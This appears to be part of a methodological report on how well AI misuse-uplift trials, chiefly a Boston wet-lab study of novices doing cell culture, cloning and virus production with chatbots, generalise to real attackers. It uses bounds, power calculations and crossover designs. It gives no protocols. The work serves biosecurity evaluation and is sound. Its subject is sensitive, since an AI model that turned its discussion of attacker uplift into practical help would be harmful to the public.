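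More data about the volunteers won't show how an effect would differ in people unlike any of them. Everyone in the Ugandan trial had enough initiative to fill in a grant application, and Huang points out that even a perfect measure of initiative would not reveal what a grant does for people who lack it. A questionnaire on violent intentions would be just as useless in Boston, because nearly everyone would presumably give the same answers.

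Egami and Hartman divide external validity into four parts, according to whether the people, the treatment, the outcome or the context differs between a study and its target. A misuse trial usually differs from a real attack in all four. The people are students instead of attackers, the treatment is a current AI model instead of a later one, the outcome involves a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, and the context is a stocked laboratory instead of a hidden one.

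Whether a characteristic belongs to the sample or to the context depends on whether it varies within the study. If some volunteers are trained and others are not, training belongs to the sample, and researchers can reweight the results to account for it. A characteristic that is the same for everyone in the trial belongs to the context. Intent is a trait of people, but it belongs to the context in a misuse trial because it does not vary among the participants. To carry a result to a new context, researchers must assume that they have measured every route by which the context changes the effect, and no form of random assignment can guarantee that they have. Egami and Hartman see no general statistical remedy for differences in treatment or outcome, and advise researchers to design both to be as close as possible to their real-world counterparts.

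However, overlap has to hold only for traits that change the uplift, and intent may change it mainly through other traits, such as persistence or willingness to spend money. If so, a very persistent volunteer can represent a very persistent attacker in that respect. This assumption about intent is more plausible when the trial uses a model without safeguards, because the model's explanation of how to keep cells alive needn't depend on why someone wants to know. With ordinary safeguards, an attacker has to disguise the purpose of a question and may get more refusals, so intent would affect the uplift directly.

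### What remains when part of the target is missing

Suppose now that a quarter of the target population belongs to a type that the invented trial did not include, such as people who have worked on weapons. The other three quarters have the same mixture as before and gain 9 points on average. If u is the unknown uplift among the missing people, then:

target average = 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × u = 6.75 + 0.25u

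If the evaluator assumes that u lies between 0 and 40 points, the answer lies between 6.75 and 16.75 points. The width of the resulting range is the missing share multiplied by the width of the assumed range, or 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. Recruiting another 10,000 people of the types already in the trial would not narrow the resulting range.

Researchers call such limits bounds, and their width depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes. With no assumptions, u could be anywhere from −100 points, if the model turned certain success into certain failure, to +100. The target average could be anywhere from −18.25 to 31.75 points, so the trial wouldn't show whether the model helps. Huang warns that assumption-free bounds tend to be extremely wide, especially when much of the target population is missing.

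Huang's formula calculates the error as in the example, by multiplying the missing share of the target population by the difference between the missing people's average effect and everyone else's. If the missing quarter gained 40 points, using 9 points for the whole target population would understate the uplift by 0.25 × 31 = 7.75 points. If they gained nothing, it would overstate the uplift by 2.25 points.

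In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator chooses a result that would change the decision and works out how different the people the trial does not represent would have to be to produce it. In the table, an average uplift of 12 points would justify stronger safeguards, and the people the trial represents gain 9.

| Share of the target missing from the trial | Average uplift if the missing people gain 0 to 40 points | Gain among the missing people that would bring the average to 12 |
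|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 to 12.1 points | 39 points |
| 25% | 6.75 to 16.75 points | 21 points |
| 50% | 4.5 to 24.5 points | 15 points |
| 100% | 0 to 40 points | 12 points |

If a tenth of the target population is missing from the sample, the decision is fairly safe, because those people would have to gain more than three times as much as trained volunteers to change it. If half is missing, they would need to gain only slightly more. In the bottom row, the calculation depends only on the assumption and not on the trial's result. Huang notes that when nobody in the target population resembles anyone in the experiment, the sample provides no information about the size of the effect there.

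Misuse trials are in the bottom row if intent itself changes the uplift, since every misuser has it. To use such a trial, an evaluator has to argue that intent makes little difference among people with similar training, persistence and so on, or put a limit on the difference. For example, an evaluator who accepts an uplift of 9 points for well-matched volunteers, and thinks intent could shift it by at most 5 points either way, should report a range of 4 to 14 points. The limit of 5 is a judgement, but stating it lets other people challenge it.

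Huang offers two ways to make such judgements less arbitrary. The first is a robustness value between 0 and 1, which was 0.37 for vocational training in Uganda. To reduce that estimate to zero, 37% of the target population would have to be missing from the trial, and the difference between missing and included people would have to explain 37% of the variation in the effect. The value for earnings was only 0.18, so a much smaller gap in coverage could overturn that result. The second is benchmarking, in which researchers treat a group they recruited as absent and see how far the estimate moves. If the invented trial had left out trained people, it would have shown an effect of 2 points when the target average was 9. An evaluator could then ask whether intent is likely to matter as much as training.

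Differences between contexts are harder to account for than differences between people, because each trial usually covers only one context. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) tried to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. They used nine terms to describe the lending conditions, but six countries allow at most five independent comparisons. More borrowers in each country would make those comparisons more precise but would not increase their number.

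In an example adapted from their simplest one, the uplift is 5 points in a one-day misuse trial that pays by the hour and 17 points in a month-long trial that pays for success. The extra time and the different pay together added 12 points, but the data don't show how much each added, so the uplift in a month-long trial with hourly pay could be almost anything. If the evaluator assumes that neither feature alone can change the uplift by more than 10 points, the extra time must have added between 2 and 10, so the uplift in question is between 7 and 15. The results rule out a limit of 5 points each, because the two changes could then add at most 10.

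Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the bounds. Nobody seems to have done this for misuse trials, although it would take little more than a table. The example also assumes that the effects of time and pay are additive. If success pay works only when people have a month to earn it, the bounds would be different.

### Why the Boston trial found no moderators

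The effect in another population depends on which traits change the uplift, and researchers can look for those traits within a trial. Hong and colleagues did this with their Boston participants, but could examine only the cell culture task because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each trait, they tested whether the effect of AI access on the odds of success rose or fell with that trait.

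| Trait | Factor by which AI's effect on the odds changed, per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Previous experience with AI models | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 |

A factor of 1 would mean that the trait made no difference to AI's effect. All four intervals include 1, and Hong and colleagues accurately concluded that they had found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. That finding is not evidence that the effect is the same for everyone.

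The intervals are far too wide to show whether AI access helps more experienced or less experienced people more. Across all participants, AI access multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. If that figure applies to someone with average laboratory experience, then at the lower end of the interval for experience, AI would multiply the odds by about 5 for a person one standard deviation below average and by 0.6, a reduction, for a person one standard deviation above. At the upper end, the factors would be 1.3 for the less experienced person and 2.4 for the more experienced one.

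Showing that uplift differs between two groups of participants takes a much larger sample than measuring the overall uplift. If a trial is split into two halves, each half's estimate is based on half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of the standard error). Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall uplift. This is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to allow about four times as many participants for testing a moderator (a characteristic that changes the size of the effect) as for testing a main effect. The rule assumes that the difference between the groups is as large as the main effect. If it is half as large, the trial needs 16 times as many participants.

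For cell culture, the 13.5-point difference between the arms had a standard error of about 8 points. If the sample were split into two equal halves, the difference in uplift between them would have a standard error of nearly 16 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, uplift would have to differ by about 44 points between the halves, for example if AI raised success by 35 points in one and lowered it by 9 in the other. Detecting a 13.5-point difference in uplift with the same reliability would take about 1,600 people. Hong and colleagues had 153, and no laboratory trial is likely to reach 1,600 soon.

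The participants were too similar to one another, as well as too few. The entry rules excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on the 30-point experience scale. Both arms averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, compared with 100 in the general population. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about people with below-average reasoning scores, and none about trained biologists.

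In both arms, people with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed, with odds nearly twice as high for each additional standard deviation, but the AI arm's advantage was about the same at every score. So a trait can strongly predict who succeeds without being a moderator, at least when the effect is measured as an odds ratio. If attackers reasoned less well than the volunteers, fewer of them would succeed at the task, but AI might still multiply their odds by the same amount.

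The number of YouTube searches is a poor moderator because people made the searches during the trial, and access to AI could have changed how many they made. In the appendix to *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman stress that the traits used to carry an effect to another population must be ones the treatment can't change.

OpenAI's comparison of biologists with students and Anthropic's data on banned accounts also don't show whether training raises or lowers the uplift from AI in laboratory work, so this is still unknown.

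### Recruiting for variety

Weighting can correct the proportions of a sample, but it can't make up for groups that are missing from it, so it is better to recruit a wider range of people at the start. In stratified recruitment, researchers choose the traits that seem most likely to change the uplift and set a quota for each group. In the invented trial, they might give 100 of the 200 places to trained people and 100 to untrained people, instead of accepting whoever answers the posters.

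Equal quotas are a sensible hedge when nobody knows the make-up of the target population. If 30% of the target population is untrained, and results vary about equally in both groups, the equal sample gives an estimate as precise as one from about 172 people recruited in the right proportions. The original sample was equivalent to 78. If 80% of the target population is untrained, the equal sample is still equivalent to about 147, while a sample of 60 untrained and 140 trained people, based on the wrong guess of 30%, would be equivalent to only about 91.

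In stratified randomisation, unlike stratified recruitment, researchers sort the people they have already recruited into groups and randomise within each. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends doing this by AI literacy and expertise in the field. It keeps the arms comparable and makes subgroup results more reliable, but it doesn't change who is in the sample. Hong and colleagues randomised separately within the morning and afternoon sessions because each session had limited laboratory space.

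Variety also conflicts with some trial researchers' preference for participants who resemble one another. Huang explains that a uniform sample can make an estimate look more robust than it is. If the participants all respond in much the same way, reweighting them hardly changes the estimate, but that may be because the researchers never recruited the people who would have responded differently.

When researchers can't estimate the exact size of an effect in the target population, Egami and Hartman suggest estimating only its direction. In this approach, called purposive variation, researchers deliberately include groups whose effects should lie on either side of the target's. Suppose a trial recruited school-leavers, laboratory technicians and biologists with doctorates, and the model helped all three. If the effect for a nurse or an engineer lies between the three groups' smallest and largest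 effects, it must also be positive. The evaluator doesn't need to know the makeup of the target population or measure every moderator.

Testing only the direction of an effect requires a much weaker assumption than reweighting does, but it also gives a weaker answer. Developers' thresholds concern substantial help, and a model that adds half a point for everyone would pass a test of direction. Each additional group also leaves fewer people in the others, which increases the standard errors. Egami and Hartman would still prioritize a variety of groups, because researchers can reduce noise in other ways, such as by using information collected before the trial, but can't add a missing group afterwards.

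Recruiters cannot set a quota for people with malicious intent, so they can only select for traits through which that intent might affect uplift. They could look for unusually persistent volunteers, or for people who already use AI all day, and compare them with more typical participants. If uplift were similar across a wide range of persistence, it would be more reasonable to expect similar uplift for a determined attacker. But someone prepared to spend three years and their savings on an attack is probably more persistent than any volunteer, so the evaluator would still be extrapolating to that person.

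## What small samples and rare successes can show

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but only for the kind of people who are in it. In the invented trial, a chatbot raised success by 4 percentage points among the volunteers but would have raised it by 9 in the target population. If one volunteer in ten succeeds without the chatbot and the trial measures exactly 4 points with 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 13 points, which includes the 9 that the evaluator is looking for. With 1,000 people in each arm, the interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the larger trial is more misleading because it seems to rule out the right answer.

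METR's follow-up study of software developers drew on a larger pool than the first study, but some people declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. Recruiting more developers who were willing to take part would not have fixed this.

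Sample size does limit what a trial can show about its own participants, especially when few of them succeed.

### How large an effect the Boston trial could detect

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their laboratory trial using pilot simulations of the three core tasks. The table compares the success rates they planned for with the ones they saw.

| Task | Control arm, planned | Control arm, observed | AI arm, planned | AI arm, observed |
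|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| DNA cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the control arm's assumed success rates for the three tasks gives 13%, but the researchers used 18.8% because they expected people who were good at cell culture to be good at virus production too. If the true rates had been 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the other arm, a trial with 75 people in each would have had 90% statistical power.

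Cloning and virus production were much harder than the pilots suggested, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. Using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues later calculated that they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% in the AI arm. If AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

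The trial would have needed about 440 people in each arm to detect that doubling with the planned 90% power. As run, it cost $1.9 million and, according to METR, took a team of four more than a year.

Once the results are in, a confidence interval is more informative than a power calculation. Four successes among 77 people and five among 76 give a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 6 points. For every 1,000 attempts by people like the participants, this means:

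- Without AI: about 66 successes.
- With AI, best estimate: about 52 successes, or 14 fewer.
- With AI, top of the interval: about 127 successes, or 61 more.

An extra 61 successes would almost double the control arm's total. The bottom of the interval is impossible, because it would mean 88 fewer successes when only about 66 people succeed without AI. The simple formula for the interval works poorly when successes are so rare. The trial is still compatible with AI having considerably reduced people's chances of success, though few people would find that plausible.

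Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If six people had finished in the AI arm instead of four, and three in the control arm instead of five, the risk ratio would have been 1.97 instead of 0.79.

### What the forecasters got wrong

The trial still ruled out some effects that informed people had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that in August 2025, while the trial was under way, Active Site asked for predictions from subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They expected 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks.

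The predicted success rate for the control arm was too high, but within the margin of error. The prediction for the AI arm fell outside it, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. The predicted uplift of 15 percentage points was also well above the interval for the difference between the arms, which had an upper limit of 6 points.

However, the forecasters' expected risk ratio of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12) is within the trial's interval, which extends to 2.62. They clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with AI, but the core result cannot show whether they overestimated how much AI would multiply a novice's chances. Part of their error was underestimating how hard cloning is.

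The respondents also forecast biological risk. Their estimates moved closer together after they learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement may have come from seeing the other forecasts, which is a weaker reason to trust it than the trial's result would be.

### What pooling the tasks adds

Because so few people finished all three core tasks, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. With 153 people, this gave them 765 pass-or-fail results instead of 153. They used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to produce a credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

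The model uses partial pooling. It estimates a separate AI effect for each task, then pulls the estimates towards one another, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants. The estimated risk ratio is 1.32 for the core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind that nobody in the trial attempted (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For that typical task, the estimated probability that AI helps at all is 86%.

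The raw risk ratio for the core sequence was below 1, but the pooled estimate was above 1 because the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. Whether this justifies revising the estimate depends on how similar the tasks are. Partial pooling assumes there is no reason in advance to expect AI to help more with one task than another. The participants' conversations with the models suggest that AI was more useful for some tasks than others. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

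The highest possible risk ratio also differs between tasks. In the control arm, 78% of people passed the pipetting task, so even if everyone in the AI arm had passed, the ratio would have been only 1.28. A "typical" ratio of 2.62 is possible only for tasks that most novices fail.

The tasks were also linked, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The published percentages imply that 14 people in the AI arm and 9 in the control arm produced the virus, a risk ratio of 1.54. But 53 people in the AI arm had passed cell culture, compared with 42 in the control arm. Of those who passed, 26% in the AI arm and 21% in the control arm produced the virus, a ratio of 1.23. This comparison isn't randomised, because AI may have affected who passed cell culture. Still, it suggests that some of the AI arm's advantage in virus production came from its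 advantage in cell culture.

Hong and colleagues decided to pool results after seeing how few people had finished, so they had more freedom to choose a method than if they had fixed their plan in advance. But they also tried three other versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates. They say the upper limit of 2.62 probably rules out larger effects on a typical task.

That limit applies to people like the participants. The model makes predictions for people outside the trial, but its information about how people vary comes entirely from 153 Boston volunteers, most of them undergraduates. A laboratory technician, or a novice with a year's practice at using chatbots for technical work, could gain more than 2.62-fold without contradicting the analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

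### When nobody succeeds

If nobody finished a harder trial, the observed success rate would be zero, but the true rate could be higher, and a simple calculation shows how much higher.

If each person has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of p, called the 95% upper bound, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Any higher value would make it even less likely that everyone fails. Solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if none of 50 people succeeds, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ 50 = 6%.

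| People who tried, none successfully | Upper bound from the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A 6% success rate would be alarming for a serious attack. In the earlier calculation with 300 willing attackers in the United States, it would mean 18 successful attacks. Lowering the upper bound to one success per 1,000 attempts would take 3,000 participants, about 20 times as many as the Boston trial had.

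The planning trials are much smaller. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had groups of about eight to ten people. If nobody in a group of ten had produced a workable plan, the true success rate among similar people could still have been as high as 26%.

Complete failure in both arms is even weaker evidence about uplift. If 50 people fail with AI and 50 fail without it, the measured uplift is zero, but that result would be unsurprising even if AI had raised the chance of success from zero to 3 or 4%. The 3 ÷ n upper bound also assumes that participants were drawn at random from the population in question. If they are proxies, the bound applies only to similar volunteers, and the attackers' success rate could be above it.

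### The few best performers

Most trials compare averages, but a rare and very harmful attack would probably come from someone far above the average. A model can change the number of such people while hardly changing the average.

Suppose scores on a long task follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that only a score above 80 would be good enough for a real attack.

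| Invented effect of AI | Mean score | Standard deviation | People above 80, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Everyone gains 2 points | 52 | 10 | 2.6 |
| The average stays the same, but scores spread out | 50 | 12 | 6.2 |

In the second row, AI adds two points to everyone's score, which nearly doubles the number of dangerous people. A trial with 75 people in each arm would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gain that small. In the third row, skilled people gain and unskilled people lose, perhaps because they can't tell when the model is wrong. The number of people scoring above 80 more than quadruples, but a comparison of averages would find no uplift however many people took part.

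The Boston results show how unevenly ability can be distributed, even in a fairly uniform sample. In the control arm, 14 of the 76 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. Five succeeded at both, though fewer than two would have been expected to if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. Five people are too few to say much about what they had in common, but researchers studying dangerous capability should be most interested in them.

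Small expert trials have the same weakness. Suppose one expert in 100 could carry out an attack with a model's help. A sample of 30 experts would have a 26% chance of including such a person, and if the researchers split the sample into two equal arms, that person would have only a 50% chance of getting the model. If only one expert in 1,000 could do it, the chance of including one would fall to 3%.

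The best of 30 experts isn't a reliable guide to the top of the profession either. On average, that person will be better than about 97% of experts, but chance could easily put them anywhere from the 90th to the 99.8th percentile. Fitting a bell curve to the 30 scores would give an estimate of how common extreme performance is, but the estimate would depend mainly on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Thirty scores can't show whether exceptional people are much more common than the curve predicts.

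A larger random sample would help, but an evaluator can learn more by selecting exceptional people directly. For example, she could give 300 experts a short qualifying test and invite the top 30 to the trial. If the short test predicts performance on the long task, the trial would provide more evidence about exceptional people, who matter most, though little about the average expert.

A sample can also lose exceptional people because they refuse to take part. METR thinks its follow-up study of developers probably lacked data on the most active adopters of AI, "who may be of most interest" (METR, 2026).

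### Scoring progress instead of success

Researchers can learn more from the same participants by recording how far each one got. Active Site notes that it could more easily detect differences on smaller parts of the work, because more people passed them. If half of the control arm passes a step, doubling the odds raises the pass rate from 50% to 67%, and a trial needs about 150 people in each arm to detect that increase with 90% power. Detecting a doubling of the odds for the core sequence required 440 people in each arm.

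Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. A model of how far people progressed in each task put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

The probabilities of 81% to 96% summarize the results better than the count of 21 out of 22. That count would almost never happen by chance if the steps were independent, but the same people appear at every step and must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. A modest early lead can therefore persist through a whole task.

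Progress is also only a stand-in for success. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, which is reasonable, since their participants had only eight weeks. But in the cloning task, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, which 12 people completed, compared with 14 in the control arm. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the models helped people start the work and were inadequate once they needed an exact DNA sequence. A score that gives equal credit for every step would hide such a bottleneck.

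### Comparing experts with themselves

Small trials with experts are also hard to interpret, because participants may differ so much in experience that chance differences between the arms outweigh any effect of AI. One participant may be a postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and another a professor with twenty. METR adds that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, so a larger sample is rarely possible.

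A crossover design avoids this by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. Half use AI first and half use it second, so practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. A crossover trial with n people is as precise as an ordinary two-arm trial with 2n ÷ (1 − r) people, where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. A crossover trial with 20 experts is therefore as precise as a two-arm trial with 200 if r is 0.8, or with 80 if r is 0.5.

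The main problem with testing the same people with and without AI is carry-over, which happens when the first condition affects performance in the second. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but they can't make an expert forget what a chatbot explained. Suppose AI adds 20 points to a score, and people who use it first keep half of that gain when they later work without it. Their measured uplift is 10 points. People who use AI second show the full 20, so the average measured uplift is 15.

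Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the two orders, but this means comparing different people, ten in each group, which brings back the noise the design was supposed to remove. They could also discard the second task, which would leave a two-arm trial of 20 people.

Dependence on AI can bias the result the other way. The online essay *Cyborg evals* argues that most software engineers now rely on AI so heavily that they work more slowly without it than engineers did before they had it. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. A crossover trial would count the extra 12 hours as uplift. The difference between working with and without AI is real for someone who has become dependent, but it overstates what AI has added to what that person could once do.

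Crossover designs work best for short tasks that draw on skills people already have. They would not have worked in Boston, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to keep cells alive is no longer a novice. They also don't solve the other problems in this section, since a sample of 20 experts is still small and made up only of experts, however precisely they are measured.

### Combining trials

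If no single trial can be large enough, researchers can combine several, usually by weighting each result by its precision. Combining the biology trials this way shows what can go wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Suppose an analyst treats that figure as an odds ratio and combines it with the odds ratio for the core sequence in Boston, which was 0.78 (interval about 0.2 to 3). The first estimate is more precise and gets about eight times the weight, so the combined odds ratio is about 3.5 (interval 2.2 to 5.4). This mostly reflects the result for problems at a computer, lowered slightly by the Boston result. It would be a poor prediction for either kind of work, even though it looks like strong evidence of a large effect.

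Statisticians can account for differences between trials by estimating how much the true effect varies among them. Two or three trials are too few to estimate this, so analysts have to use a figure from other research. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* does this for METR's first trial with developers, which had found that AI slowed them down. If effects varied as much between repeats of that trial as they do between trials in medicine and economics, 95% of the results would fall between −55% and +193%, where positive numbers mean a slowdown. The probability that AI slows such developers down on average would be between 66% and 79%. So a single trial, even a careful one, may be of little use for predicting the result of the next.

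TrTrials would be easier to combine if they used the same tasks and control conditions. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared task libraries, with contributions from a consortium of organisations. One also suggested asking experts and decision-makers before a trial how well its tasks represent their real-world counterparts, so that nobody can adjust the answer to suit the result.

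Combining trials reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that the trials share. Ten trials with undergraduates would give a more precise estimate for undergraduates than one trial would, but that estimate could still be wrong for potential misusers.

### One task for everyone

METR's November 2026 pilot deals with several of these problems. Everyone sped up the same piece of machine-learning code, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR estimates that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6.

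The outcome is a running time, so every participant contributes a measurement and the result doesn't depend on a handful of successes. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't withhold tasks they wanted to use AI for, as developers had in the earlier study. Nobody had to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts had less reason to refuse to take part.

METR describes this as a pilot of a method, and the result comes from one task. More participants would give a better estimate of the speed-up on that piece of code, but would not show whether the speed-up is larger or smaller on other work. A misuse trial with this design would also need a separate estimate of how much the older model adds to an internet search.

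## Motivation, persistence and skill with AI

Two people with the same training can get very different amounts of help from the same chatbot if one cares more about the result or is better at using AI. Recruiters can match volunteers to potential misusers on training, at least roughly. Matching them on commitment is much harder, because paying students can't give them an attacker's motivation. Skill with AI is easier to find or teach, but the Boston laboratory trial allowed only four hours for teaching it, and many participants apparently left some of the models' abilities unused.

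### What volunteers have at stake

The Boston trial paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, though Hong and colleagues do not say whether completing it meant succeeding at the tasks or only staying to the end. Even the most motivated participants had only 156 hours, because the rules barred them from reading up on cell culture or cloning outside their sessions. Someone who worked full-time on a private plan for a year would have about 2,000 hours.

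It isn't obvious how the extra time would affect the uplift. Suppose a person has the same chance of succeeding in each week of trying, and AI doubles that chance.

| Invented task | Time spent | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard (5% a week without AI) | 1 week | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Moderately hard | 8 weeks | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| Moderately hard | 1 year | 93% | 99.6% | 7 points |
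| Very hard (0.1% a week without AI) | 8 weeks | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| Very hard | 1 year | 5.1% | 9.9% | 4.8 points |

On the moderately hard task, the uplift measured in an eight-week trial would be more than three times the uplift over a year, because someone who kept trying for a year would almost certainly succeed without AI, and AI would mainly save them time. On the very hard task, the uplift measured in the same trial would be only a sixth of the uplift over a year. A serious attack is probably more like the very hard task, so short trials may well understate how many percentage points AI adds to a persistent attacker's chance of success. The example ignores learning and boredom, either of which could change the figures a lot.

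The Boston volunteers were motivated. They attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, and the two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, so, as Paskov and colleagues point out, part of a measured effect may come from what people expect AI to do for them. Control participants who feel disadvantaged might stop trying, which would inflate the measured uplift. Control participants in Boston did become more convinced over the summer that AI would have helped them, but their continued attendance and similar reported effort ease this concern.

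### Playing a role

Some trials try to make up for volunteers' lack of motive by asking them to role-play. In RAND's 2024 planning study, for example, the teams played attackers. Security researchers have tested how role-playing changes behaviour, but they studied people protecting a password rather than people planning an attack.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, paid 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, $25 each to do online banking in a Harvard classroom. Twenty-eight people used their own accounts. The other 39 played the role of a doctor and used a test account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor was worried about keeping the password safe. As the participants logged in, the researchers showed them increasingly obvious signs that someone might be intercepting the connection. The last sign was a full-page browser warning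 in place of the password page.

Among people with usable data, 22 of the 35 role-players (63%) went past the warning and entered the password, compared with 8 of the 22 people using their own accounts (36%). The groups' overall security scores differed significantly (P = 0.037), but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because role-players who had read nothing about security did not differ significantly from people using their own accounts. Reminding role-players about security didn't help. Of those who received the reminder, 71% entered the password, compared with 56% of those who did not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

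Real stakes made no difference when the warning sign was subtler. When the browser stopped showing that the connection was secure, all 63 people whose responses the researchers could confirm entered their passwords, including those with their own money at risk. Having something to lose doesn't help people who fail to notice the danger, and a determined novice who can't tell that a DNA sequence is wrong may likewise keep using it.

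Studies can also distort which passwords people choose, though perhaps less. Researchers compared the passwords that 645 people chose in a study with their real passwords. The study passwords were generally a useful guide to the real ones, but about three in ten people behaved differently than they normally would.

Both comparisons measure how people behaved, not how much an intervention changed their behaviour, and motivation could increase or reduce how much AI helps. A determined person might gain more from a chatbot by asking follow-up questions and comparing several models' answers. Or they might gain less, because without a chatbot they would have worked through the textbooks that a bored volunteer ignores. In the banking study, Schechter and colleagues gave the security reminder only to role-players, so they could not see whether it would have worked better on people with their own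 money at risk.

Experiments on pay are a little more informative, although most use short tasks. Paying for results tends to help when lack of effort limits performance, as in memorising or checking, and to help much less when people lack the necessary skill. Very large rewards can even make performance worse. In an experiment in rural India, people who could win several months' typical spending by playing games of memory and concentration did worse than people playing for much less. The freelance programmers who believed that real customers would use their password code also did no better than students who knew they were in a study, though the two groups differed in other ways. These results are a reason to doubt that higher stakes reliably make people perform better, but they don't show what years of commitment would do.

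### Attackers who are worse than volunteers

Discussions of proxy participants often assume that the real attacker is more patient and careful than a paid student. Some are. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Boston participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which comes to roughly 850 over the whole trial. (The researcher's intentions were unclear, but the persistence wasn't.)

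By contrast, the two people who mailed ricin letters in 2013 each tried to frame someone they had fallen out with, and federal agents arrested both within weeks. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed despite its money and trained scientists. People committed to a cause may still lack the skill for a long technical project, and some of the traits that lead people to violence could make them bad at it. An impulsive person may abandon a method after one failure, and someone who suspects everybody can't ask a colleague for help when their cell cultures keep dying.

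Secrecy could also increase the uplift. Someone who is afraid to ask other people for help has more to gain from a chatbot than a student who could ask a professor. The Boston trial partly reproduced this situation by forbidding participants to post questions online or message anyone.

A conscientious undergraduate may outperform the typical would-be attacker but fall well short of the most capable one. These errors might partly cancel in an estimate of average uplift. They matter more for judging the worst case, which depends on the few attackers who are more committed than any volunteer.

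### What the Boston participants did with AI

The four-hour introduction to AI covered how to write prompts, upload images and documents, and guard against invented answers. Its self-paced exercises used generic scenarios and no examples from the study's tasks, so the course did not teach participants, for instance, to photograph a dish of cells and ask the AI whether the cells looked healthy.

Participants had study smartphones as well as laptops, but 40% of the AI arm apparently never uploaded an image. That figure is probably a little too high, because Hong and colleagues could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all AI use. Participants' total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

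People who used AI more were not clearly more successful. At cell culture, each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Applied to the AI arm's 69% success rate, that interval puts a heavier user's chance of success anywhere from 61% to 86%. For images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more use brings more success, and suggest that using AI well may require more prompting skill than participants had. The suggestion is reasonable, but the data on use are weak evidence for it. The interval is wide enough to include a strong benefit from heavier use. The researchers did not assign people to use AI more or less, and people whose cells keep dying have more to ask about, which could hide a real benefit from asking. The number of tokens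 is also a poor measure of skill, because a skilled user may need fewer questions to get the same help.

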